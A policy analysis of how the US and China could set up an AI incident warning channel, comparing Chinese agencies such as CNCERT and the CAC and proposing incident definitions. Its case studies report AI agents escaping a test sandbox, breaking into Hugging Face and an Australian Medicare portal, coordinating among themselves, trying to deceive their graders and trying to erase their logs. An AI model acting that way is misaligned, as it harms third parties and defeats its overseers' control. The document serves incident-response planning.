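Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a kind of declaration, with general principles and a broad list of dangers. Version 1.0 recognised that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons. It mentioned loss of control only as an extreme case in which AI became self-aware, and grouped it with indirect effects such as job losses and data centres' electricity use.

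Version 2.0, released a year later on 15 September 2025, is far more practical. It contains more than 30 measures for different stages of an AI system's life, including ways to return to an earlier version, activity logs and kill switches. It also introduces a way to grade risks. The Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, because it directly addresses loss of control and the misuse of AI for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

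CNCERT organised the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote version 2.0, according to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated. It therefore has contacts among the people who understand the models, even if its own staff do not test many. Version 2.0's list of risks now serves as a roadmap for new technical standards, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies involved in AI. A new TC260 working group on AI safety and security is leading many of those standards.

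By September 2026 there was a version 3.0, which names some of the dangers that most worry American researchers. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, said in an Indian Express interview, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, that they include models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of a test environment. The new version also asks developers to check safety during training. Zhao credits version 3.0 to TC260, and CNCERT's share in it is less clear.

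All three versions are non-binding guidance. China's binding rules are mainly in its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service, and some services need a security assessment before launch. However, no independent evaluator has a legal right to monitor a model throughout its training.

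This leaves a gap where an incident channel would need information. If an agent escaped from a private test at a Chinese laboratory that had not yet offered the model to anyone, the Interim Measures might not apply, although China's general rules on reporting network incidents might. CNCERT could learn about the escape from the victims, as CAISI might in America.

Still, the framework gives the two sides something to talk about. The imaginary accident in the Chinese hospital began with an escape from a test environment, and CAISI has also published guidance on incidents during training and testing. Engineers from both bodies could compare the two documents without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

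### Frontier testing and public accusations

CNCERT offers testing services, but its profile describes tests of cybersecurity and standards for telecoms networks. The Asia Society names the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes in Beijing, but not CNCERT, as the Chinese institutions building serious ability to evaluate frontier models. CNCERT's work organising experts to write a list of risks is quite different from measuring whether a particular model poses them.

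How much this matters depends on the task. If CAISI wanted to compare methods for measuring whether a model can design a pathogen, CNCERT would have to bring in outside experts. If an AI agent were moving through a hospital's computers, CNCERT's ordinary skills would cover much of the early work, which is to read the logs and cut off the connections. Its engineers would need outside help later to work out why the agent had behaved that way and whether other copies would do the same.

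CNCERT also takes part in China's public disputes with the United States over hacking. In December 2024 it said it had handled two cyberattacks on Chinese technology organisations and blamed a suspected US intelligence agency. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's foreign intelligence service, accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time, and CNCERT published the technical report on the case. American officials are likely to find the second case more troubling because CNCERT supplied the evidence for an intelligence service's accusation.

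But CISA has done much the same. It has joined the NSA and the FBI in publishing warnings about Chinese state hackers. National response teams are supposed to investigate attacks on their own countries, and sooner or later they name a suspect. The main danger for a channel is that a Chinese report might cite a frank American message about an accident as evidence of an attack. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, who suggest that the State Department lead the American side, would keep the channel to factual, technical information and handle elsewhere any incident that one government blames on the other. That is sensible, but it would not settle every case, because at the start of an incident nobody may know whether it was an accident.

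### Where the technical details might go

China's rules on security flaws are a harder problem. Under the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in effect since 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own software or equipment must report it to an MIIT platform within two days. The platform must then share the report with CNCERT and a notification centre run by the police ministry. Two days is often too short to fix a flaw, so officials may learn of it while it can still be exploited.

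*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that CNCERT in turn shared vulnerability reports with partner organisations, including an office of the MSS. Sheehan also lists the MSS as a participant in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. An American company that told CAISI exactly how its agent had broken into the hospital would therefore have good reason to ask who in Beijing would read the explanation.

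The 2021 rules cover flaws in products, not warnings from foreign governments, and there is no public evidence of what CNCERT would do with such a warning. The Americans would be prudent to assume that the MSS could see it. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, but it applies equally to universities and laboratories, so choosing another Chinese partner would give the Americans little protection. They would do better to limit what they send to any Chinese partner.

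In the hospital case, CAISI could immediately give CNCERT the basic facts it would need to find and stop the agent. If the agent had found an unknown flaw in a product, CAISI could tell the maker first and send CNCERT the details once a fix was available. This precaution would have limits, because a maker that sells in China would probably have to report the flaw to MIIT within two days anyway.

The rules could also obstruct messages in the other direction. They forbid people and organisations that discover flaws from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. CNCERT might cite this ban as the reason it could not tell CAISI how a Chinese agent had got into an American network, whether or not the ban covers exchanges between governments.

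The Chinese government says the rules are meant to prevent security risks, and they forbid anyone to use a flaw to endanger networks. The European Union also requires quick reporting. Its Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. China's rules are considerably broader, though, because they also cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

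Beijing has a similar worry. American agencies keep some flaws secret for spying, after a formal review of whether to disclose them. In 2013 leaked NSA documents suggested that the agency had put a back door into a random-number generator in the standards published by NIST, CAISI's parent. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. More recently, according to the Asia Society, close cooperation between the US government and leading AI companies has reinforced a perception in Beijing that the American laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. The June executive order probably strengthened that perception by putting the NSA at the centre of model testing. A CNCERT engineer could reasonably wonder whether the hospital's network logs, sent to CAISI to help trace the agent, would end up at the NSA.

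Neither side can remove this suspicion by promising good behaviour, since neither can check how the other handles the information it receives. Sharing only a short list of useful but harmless facts is easier to defend. For example, the Americans would lose very little if the MSS read the address of a server that an American AI agent had hijacked.

### Who handles what in Beijing

CNCERT is only one of many Chinese bodies with some responsibility for AI. Sheehan suggests different counterparts for different subjects.

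| Subject of the talks | Chinese counterpart that Sheehan suggests |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing, evaluation and standards for frontier models | The CAC and the bodies under it |
| AI policy as a whole, including development | The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency |
| Where the science is going and its long-term effects | The Ministry of Science and Technology |
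| Practical applications and industry standards | MIIT |
| International governance | The Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission |

Sheehan admits that outsiders can see little of the bureaucratic rivalries behind such a chart, and that some of the chart is informed speculation. He also points out that Washington cannot choose its counterparts. The two sides will negotiate over who attends, as over everything else.

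In his account, the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while powerful officials often have no experience of foreign talks and little interest in them. CNCERT is a partial exception because it has hundreds of foreign partners and sits under the CAC, which has real power.

The obvious alternative to CNCERT is the CAC itself. It began in 2011 as an office to tighten control of the internet and is now the country's main internet regulator and censor, according to the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021). Unlike CAISI, it can tell companies what to do. Developers must register generative AI services with it, which the Asia Society describes as the main form of clearance for such services. Until recently, the CAC tested models mostly for what it calls "content security",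 meaning whether their output might violate the government's controls on speech. Over about the past two years, it has also turned to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents.

The CAC has excellent access to the leadership. It is the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi used to chair and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs. The Asia Society expects AI warnings that pass through the CAC to reach top leaders quickly. CNCERT could benefit from this route, and few American engineers have one as direct.

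However, this route does not lead to He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart and the Chinese official in charge of the talks. He Lifeng used to run the NDRC and still has strong ties there, while the CAC reports through Cai, Xi's chief of staff. In an emergency, Cai might hear from CNCERT while He Lifeng was still waiting for a call from Bessent. If the two channels gave different accounts, the Chinese leadership could be more confused than if it had a single slow channel.

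The CAC would also be an awkward public partner for Washington. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Lutnick attacked "censorship" when he renamed CAISI, and he might be reluctant to explain why the office now worked with China's chief censor. Elmgren and Koh note that the CAC is both a party organ and a state body, and propose that it take part as a state body. That would help with protocol, but Zhuang would still hold both posts. Sheehan thinks the CAC could lead a working group on testing and standards, but not the whole delegation, because it focuses mostly on domestic matters and has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

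Making CNCERT the Chinese counterpart would ease this problem. The Americans would deal with engineers who already partner with many other governments' response teams and who could still pass messages to the CAC's leaders.

### CnAISDA and the testing laboratories

The arrangement behind CnAISDA is less promising than its name suggests. CnAISDA looks like CAISI's natural partner because China usually presents it abroad as its counterpart to an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

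According to Sheehan, China founded CnAISDA partly because it did not want to miss the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the Biden administration was preparing to host in 2024. Foreign experts told the Chinese that they would need an institute to be considered for an invitation, and some leading Chinese specialists pressed the government to found one. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to run it. The government eventually set up CnAISDA as an association of existing organisations, and it debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is not formally part of the government, although people in China told Sheehan that it comes under the NDRC.

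CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research institute under MIIT. The policy scholar Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, lent it their prestige. The association tests no models, though several members do. Sheehan finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond what its members already had.

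CAISI could learn a lot from those members, but CnAISDA could not give it an official answer about an incident. Beijing may also stop using the association. In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that a new international AI organisation promoted by China would in effect replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. In 2026, the Asia Society still treated CnAISDA as a likely participant in the talks, but hoped they would concentrate China's testing in a smaller, more powerful group of its members.

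The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a strong candidate for such a group. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The laboratory's staff could discuss with CAISI how to set up a test or interpret a surprising result. But they have no authority to pass on a government warning, and CAISI would be unwise to treat a scientist's informal opinion as Beijing's position.

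CAICT is closer to the state. MIIT uses its subordinate bodies, including CAICT, to set industry standards and test and certify products. CAICT's 2025 annual report on AI safety included test results for fifteen models, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT would be a practical partner for comparing measurements. But it answers to MIIT, whose main interest is getting industry to use AI, while the CAC writes the binding rules.

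Some good researchers would be difficult to include for reasons unrelated to their work. In March 2025 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, restricting exports of American technology to the academy. Commerce lawyers would presumably want to review any technical exchange with the academy, and the review might take longer than the exchange itself.

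### The Foreign Ministry

The Foreign Ministry is the only Chinese candidate whose main job is talking to other governments. Its Department of Arms Control now coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and the department's head, Sun Xiaobo, has co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Sheehan thinks this department would do better than the North America and Oceania department that led the Chinese side in Geneva.

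The ministry could not handle an incident by itself. The Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. It relies on think tanks, especially Tsinghua's, for expertise. A diplomat could deliver an American warning to the right office, but would probably have to ask CNCERT or the CAC what it meant.

The Department of Arms Control and CNCERT jointly ran a workshop with Cambodia's Foreign Ministry on responding to computer security incidents, according to Cybil Portal's *China*. Running a workshop is much easier than handling a crisis with the United States, but the department's diplomats and CNCERT's engineers have already worked together in front of foreigners.

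### Which pair should talk

Nobody, including the leading AI companies, appears to have publicly proposed linking CAISI directly to CNCERT. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI gets ahead of people and for shared safety standards among developers. They do not mention CAISI, CNCERT or China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay the same day. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he asked for American safety legislation, including government power to halt the development of dangerous models, and backed three bills to tighten export restrictions.

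Amodei (2026) had gone a little further towards the idea in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The last of his three steps was for the US and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but he named no agencies on either side when outlining it.

Several other proposals come closer. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with a coordinating group and several subgroups, which would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff. This body could easily include both CAISI and CNCERT, but it would be much larger than a single pair of institutes. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the risks of automated AI research and on methods of verification. This leaves open which Chinese body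 would count as the institute. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting and on methods for evaluating models, according to AI Safety in China. CNCERT suits the exchanges on incident reporting, and the laboratories suit those on evaluation.

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) propose the most developed pairing of agencies. They would pair the State Department and CAISI with China's Foreign Ministry and relevant departments of the CAC. They also consider letting the CAC lead, which would make technical experts easier to reach. They do not single out CNCERT, but it is the part of the CAC's system that already takes incident reports from abroad.

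The table compares this option with three simpler ones. Its judgements are inferences from what each body does now.

| Pairing | Passing on a warning | Comparing tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and CNCERT | CNCERT is ready, CAISI is not | Weak on the Chinese side | Neither can speak for its government without approval |
| CAISI and CnAISDA | Poor | Good, through the member laboratories | An agency would face an association with no clear powers |
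| CISA and CNCERT | Good for ordinary intrusions | Weak on both sides | Mutual accusations of hacking |
| State Department and CAISI with Foreign Ministry and CAC | Good, if technical staff can talk directly | Possible, with help from Chinese laboratories | Four bodies to coordinate |

The hospital case could also happen in reverse. An agent could escape from a test at a Chinese company and get into the computers of an American water utility. The utility's engineers would see only an intrusion from machines in China.

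CISA could write to CNCERT that same day, since CNCERT accepts reports from foreign response teams and gives them priority. CISA would send the addresses of the machines and the times of the intrusion, and CNCERT could ask the company hosting the machines to disconnect them. With luck this would stop the agent before either side knew what it was. But to CISA the episode would look much like the Chinese hacking it deals with every week, and if CNCERT assured it that this one was an accident, CISA might well trust that assurance no more than usual.

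CAISI would instead ask which model was running, what task the company had set and whether the agent had copied itself elsewhere. CNCERT may not know, but the CAC could press the company to tell it. CNCERT could then send CAISI an account for American engineers to compare with the utility's logs. If the two matched, the Chinese explanation would be more believable, although a careful attacker could prepare a matching story.

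CnAISDA might be able to put CAISI in touch with the best-informed expert. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, may know how the model behaves better than anyone at CNCERT. But CnAISDA cannot make the company hand over its records, and the White House is unlikely to decide against retaliation because a respected professor thought the incident was a mistake.

The IAPS arrangement would let diplomats give an official assurance while engineers supplied the evidence. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) likewise want both delegations to include senior officials and technical experts. But involving diplomats would slow communication. If the State Department had to consult CAISI before writing to China's Foreign Ministry, which then had to consult the CAC, the water supply might be cut off before anyone replied. To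 avoid this, the engineers would need permission to exchange basic facts immediately, with the diplomats copied in.

With that change, the IAPS option is the best of the four for warnings, and CNCERT should be the technical desk on its Chinese side. The direct line between CAISI and CNCERT would then be part of a larger channel, so the two agencies would not have to handle the politics alone. CISA should also remain able to write to CNCERT about ordinary intrusions, which will still be far more common than runaway agents. Comparing tests is a separate job, which CAISI would do better to take up with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, under CnAISDA's name if Beijing prefers.

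Beijing may prefer another body. Sheehan thinks the NDRC would be a logical leader for the Chinese delegation because of its ties to He Lifeng. If Beijing agrees, CNCERT's warnings will need to go to He's staff as well as up through the CAC to Cai Qi.

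## Defining an AI incident and passing on a warning

The September lists did not settle which incidents warrant a warning, and neither desk can send one until the two governments agree on that. Bessent expects each side to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. But no public statement explains what the recipient should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out just before the Shenzhen summit.

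In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website and an American company's servers. If the victims had been Chinese, some of the proposed definitions of an AI incident would have called for a warning to Beijing and others would not.

### Proposed definitions and thresholds

Elmgren and Koh propose a narrow definition of an AI incident: a single event in which an AI system endangers lives or property, whether through a fault, a break-in, misuse or unexpected behaviour. The event must also need "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, because those need patient repair rather than an emergency message.

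The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". These definitions are far too broad for a hotline, since a chatbot that infringed someone's copyright could qualify as an incident. Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from the OECD's reporting framework to design a common form, but China is not an OECD member and may prefer to start from its own text.

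The analysts who spoke to VOA suggested triggers instead. Triolo proposed a low threshold, which would be met if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but set no threshold.

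*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief, would have each government report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. These thresholds are much too low, since they would require the US to notify China if a self-driving car badly injured two people in Phoenix. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, goes to the other extreme, defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

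*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria on ten incidents and found that most of the triggers in SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require harm to have happened already. This is a flaw because a developer may discover that its model has been stolen but never learn what the thief does with it. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate three kinds of incident at once, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helping someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

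### Hugging Face and Medicare

The Hugging Face intrusion began as an OpenAI test of how well its models, including a prototype never meant for release, could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but on 8 July the models got online through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its servers, partly with login credentials they had found online, and downloaded four private collections of code.

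OpenAI had already missed two chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged strange network activity, but staff traced it to the test and let it continue. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed Artifactory, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing two days later.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day.

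It took longer still to learn how big the attack was. In late August the research organisation METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had supposed that only one or two were involved. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made themselves.

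The Australian breach came earlier but stayed hidden for longer. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it broke into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. It did not reach patient records.

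The Medicare breach by an OpenAI agent happened on 18 June. The government's systems failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants an investigation to find out why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing old tests because of Hugging Face, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The warning came 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Services Australia took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

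Suppose the agents had instead broken into ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, and a Chinese health insurance portal. The answers in the table are inferences from each definition's wording.

| Definition or threshold | Warning about ModelScope? | Warning about the health portal? |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS: danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably | Probably not |
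| OECD: harm from an AI system | Yes, as an incident | As a hazard, at least |
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | No |
| The policy brief's numbers | Probably, if the clean-up costs count | Perhaps |
| SB 53 | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Gomez and colleagues | Yes, for loss of control | Probably, at a lower level of urgency |

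Chan's threshold might have produced no warning in either case. That seems like the wrong result for ModelScope, whose engineers would have been watching hundreds of American machines attack their servers. Triolo's trigger works better and is easier to apply. Engineers can often tell from their logs within hours that an agent got in, but may need weeks to work out how much damage it did.

Taken literally, though, Triolo's trigger would include trivial cases. OpenAI's agents also collected data from three other Australian public bodies, but the data from one of them, the national health statistics institute, appears to have been public already. A better rule would be to warn the other government when an agent, acting outside its instructions, gets past the access controls on a system in that country. This would cover both ModelScope and the portal.

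The rule should also let officials treat related events as one incident. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for considering each incident alone, whereas the EU's rules for banks require them to combine incidents that share a cause. None of OpenAI's early alerts looked like an emergency by itself. A notifying government could likewise dismiss four small intrusions one by one and miss that the same model was behind all of them.

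### Attacks, stolen models and borrowed ones

Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken in, and four days passed before OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible. If the channel covered only accidents, a Chinese victim would have to show that the intruder meant no harm before asking Washington for help.

Elmgren and Koh avoid part of this problem by including misuse by non-state groups. They exclude incidents that one government blames on the other. This exclusion should take effect when a government formally makes the accusation, not when an official first suspects the other side. Even then, since a hospital needs its computers back whoever is to blame, engineers should be allowed to keep exchanging whatever they need to shut the agent down.

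The exclusion leaves out one very dangerous kind of accident, in which an agent belonging to an army or a spy agency exceeds its orders. Neither government is likely to admit to owning such an agent in a message between two civilian offices. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world and setting up a separate group for military cybersecurity.

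Stolen weights are a harder case. Anyone with a copy of a frontier model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Elmgren and Koh would count theft by third parties as an incident, while SB 53 counts a theft only if harm such as death or injury follows. But if an American laboratory's best model were stolen, Washington would suspect Beijing first. A warning could alert Chinese spies that the theft had been noticed, or, if a criminal gang had the weights, lead China's agencies to seek a copy. The United States would probably say nothing until it knew who the thief was, and might then disclose only that a model with strong hacking skills was in unauthorized hands and what its attacks looked like. The two governments could include stolen weights in the definition, but neither should count on hearing about a theft promptly.

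Bessent's phrase about each side's own models raises another difficulty. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Suppose a gang in a third country used one to attack an American hospital. The model would be Chinese, but its developer would have no logs of the attack and CNCERT might not know about it. The duty to warn should fall on the government of the country where the company running the agent, or the computers it runs on, are located, because a model's country of origin is a poor guide to who can switch it off.

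### The IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier framework to govern when the two governments use the channel and how it works in each case. A single threshold would treat an AI agent exploring a statistics website the same as a hospital shutdown. Their preview of the proposal does not define the tiers, but it draws on a distinction by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

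NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, defines the terms. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments to prevent accidents. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Incident response is containing the incident and repairing the damage. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because they want the channel to be voluntary, and "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands.

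These three activities could become three tiers. CAISI and CNCERT could exchange a monthly summary of near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, which would also give both desks practice. They would send an immediate notification about an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. If an agent were still moving through a hospital, their engineers would stay on the line until it stopped, while ministers followed events. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a companion to the work by Gomez and colleagues, also proposes an alert for a near miss if it reveals a risk that other developers or countries have not dealt with.

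Someone would have to write these definitions and revise them as accidents happen. The main attraction of the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose is that it would provide a place to do this. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up the notification procedure, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They also want to introduce it in phases, which seems wise, because the governments could open a warning desk with a rough definition and improve it through the dialogue, instead of delaying the desk for years while they argue over a perfect one.

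### What developers must report at home

A government can pass on only what it knows, and neither country requires its developers to report every serious AI accident.

The closest US equivalent is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may share reports with the federal government but does not have to.

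SB 53 could also miss the accident in the Chinese hospital. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that merely explored the hospital's network might not qualify. Gomez and colleagues identify just one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the programs that graded their tests, but lawyers could disagree about whether this made the July intrusion reportable.

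New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. No federal law imposes a similar duty. The Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a fuller system, in which developers would notify a government agency, which would help change their safety procedures. The industry may not resist mandatory disclosure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australian lawmakers in October that the company would support it, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

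China's rules set much shorter deadlines, but they mainly cover the victims of incidents. Under measures the CAC brought into force in November 2025, an ordinary network operator that suffers a "relatively major" or worse cybersecurity incident has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. For the more serious grades, that office then has an hour to tell the CAC. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to make their first report. CNCERT runs the hotline and website that receive reports, which is another reason to choose it as the Chinese desk.

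These measures would require a Chinese hospital to report an intrusion if it noticed one and the damage was serious enough. They are less clear on whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had escaped and broken into a hospital in Ohio, because the developer's own network might be undamaged.

The rules written for AI do not fill this gap. Companies that offer generative AI services must "promptly" stop illegal content or misuse and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But an agent in a private test is not yet a service. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies, with four grades of severity and instructions for companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover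 harmful content, leaked or corrupted data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. They do not mention loss of control, so an AI agent that attacks somebody else fits none of these types well.

China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That gives officials a reason to prepare for one, but doesn't establish whom a laboratory should call. Chinese companies also have little practice in reporting AI risks to outsiders. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public, but CAISI would have few published reports to compare with a message from CNCERT.

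### From the first alert to a joint review

Detection depends on people as much as on software. OpenAI's tools raised an alarm in June, but the staff on call let the test continue. The company is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must report to their superiors, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of other organisations' security. CAISI could ask every developer to adopt a similar list and to contact CAISI whenever a listed behaviour involved a foreign system.

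The developer's call should be short, because a hospital can do more with three facts on the first day than with a complete account much later. The complete account of the Hugging Face intrusion took more than a month. Kwon said OpenAI would now contact affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened, and it had recently told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

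CAISI's engineers would then need to find out whether the incident was real, whether the agent was still running and whether anything in China was affected. The company's logs would usually be enough for a first answer. At Hugging Face the agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions, but OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its monitoring systems read. CAISI should still ask for copies of the logs early, in case a future model is better at tampering with them.

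In the first year or two, a political official will probably insist on seeing every message, even one with only basic facts. A time limit would prevent long delays. If nobody objects within, say, two hours, the basic facts should go out.

CNCERT would acknowledge the message within an hour, with a reference number and the name of the engineer handling it. If CAISI heard nothing, it would try another route, such as the embassy. But an acknowledgement does not guarantee that anyone acts. American delegates recently warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, China's system of internet controls, to protect them from AI. According to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, one person familiar with the talks thought the Chinese leadership was overconfident about the firewall. CNCERT's engineers presumably know its limits, but they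 may have to persuade their superiors that the hospital is in danger.

CAISI would then send updates at fixed times, even when it had nothing new to report, and correct its earlier mistakes, which are inevitable. If the United States had told China in July that one or two agents were involved, and METR had then counted 700, the first message would have looked like a lie. Corrections would look less like admissions of guilt if CAISI sent them routinely.

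The joint review would come weeks later. METR wants independent researchers to lead or check investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Companies in either country are unlikely to give the other country's agency that access. The policy brief's suggestion that developers from both countries review the reports together has the same problem, because the developers are competitors and the American ones accuse Chinese firms of copying their models. Instead, each government could have its own experts investigate, and the two sides could then meet to compare timelines and agree on changes to the procedure.

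### A usable message

For the hospital case, CAISI's first message to CNCERT could fit on one page. It would contain:

- a reference number, the time in UTC, and an engineer to call;
- what happened, for example that an AI agent left a test at an American company at 02:10 and entered a network that appears to belong to a hospital in Wuhan;
- how confident CAISI is of each fact, and whether it comes from the company's logs or from a guess;
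- the internet addresses, account names and file names by which the hospital's engineers can recognise the agent;
- whether the agent is still running, and whether the company can stop it from its end;
- what the hospital should do now, such as disconnecting two servers but leaving them switched on so that the evidence survives;
- what CAISI does not yet know, and when it will write again.

The policy brief would also include a model card, a developer's published description of a model. That would be useful for a public model, but the accidents at Hugging Face and Medicare mainly involved internal prototypes, which may not have one. A sentence about what the agent can do and what task it had would help the hospital more. The message should go out in both languages, with the addresses and times in a standard format that CNCERT's software can read directly.

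### How long a warning would take

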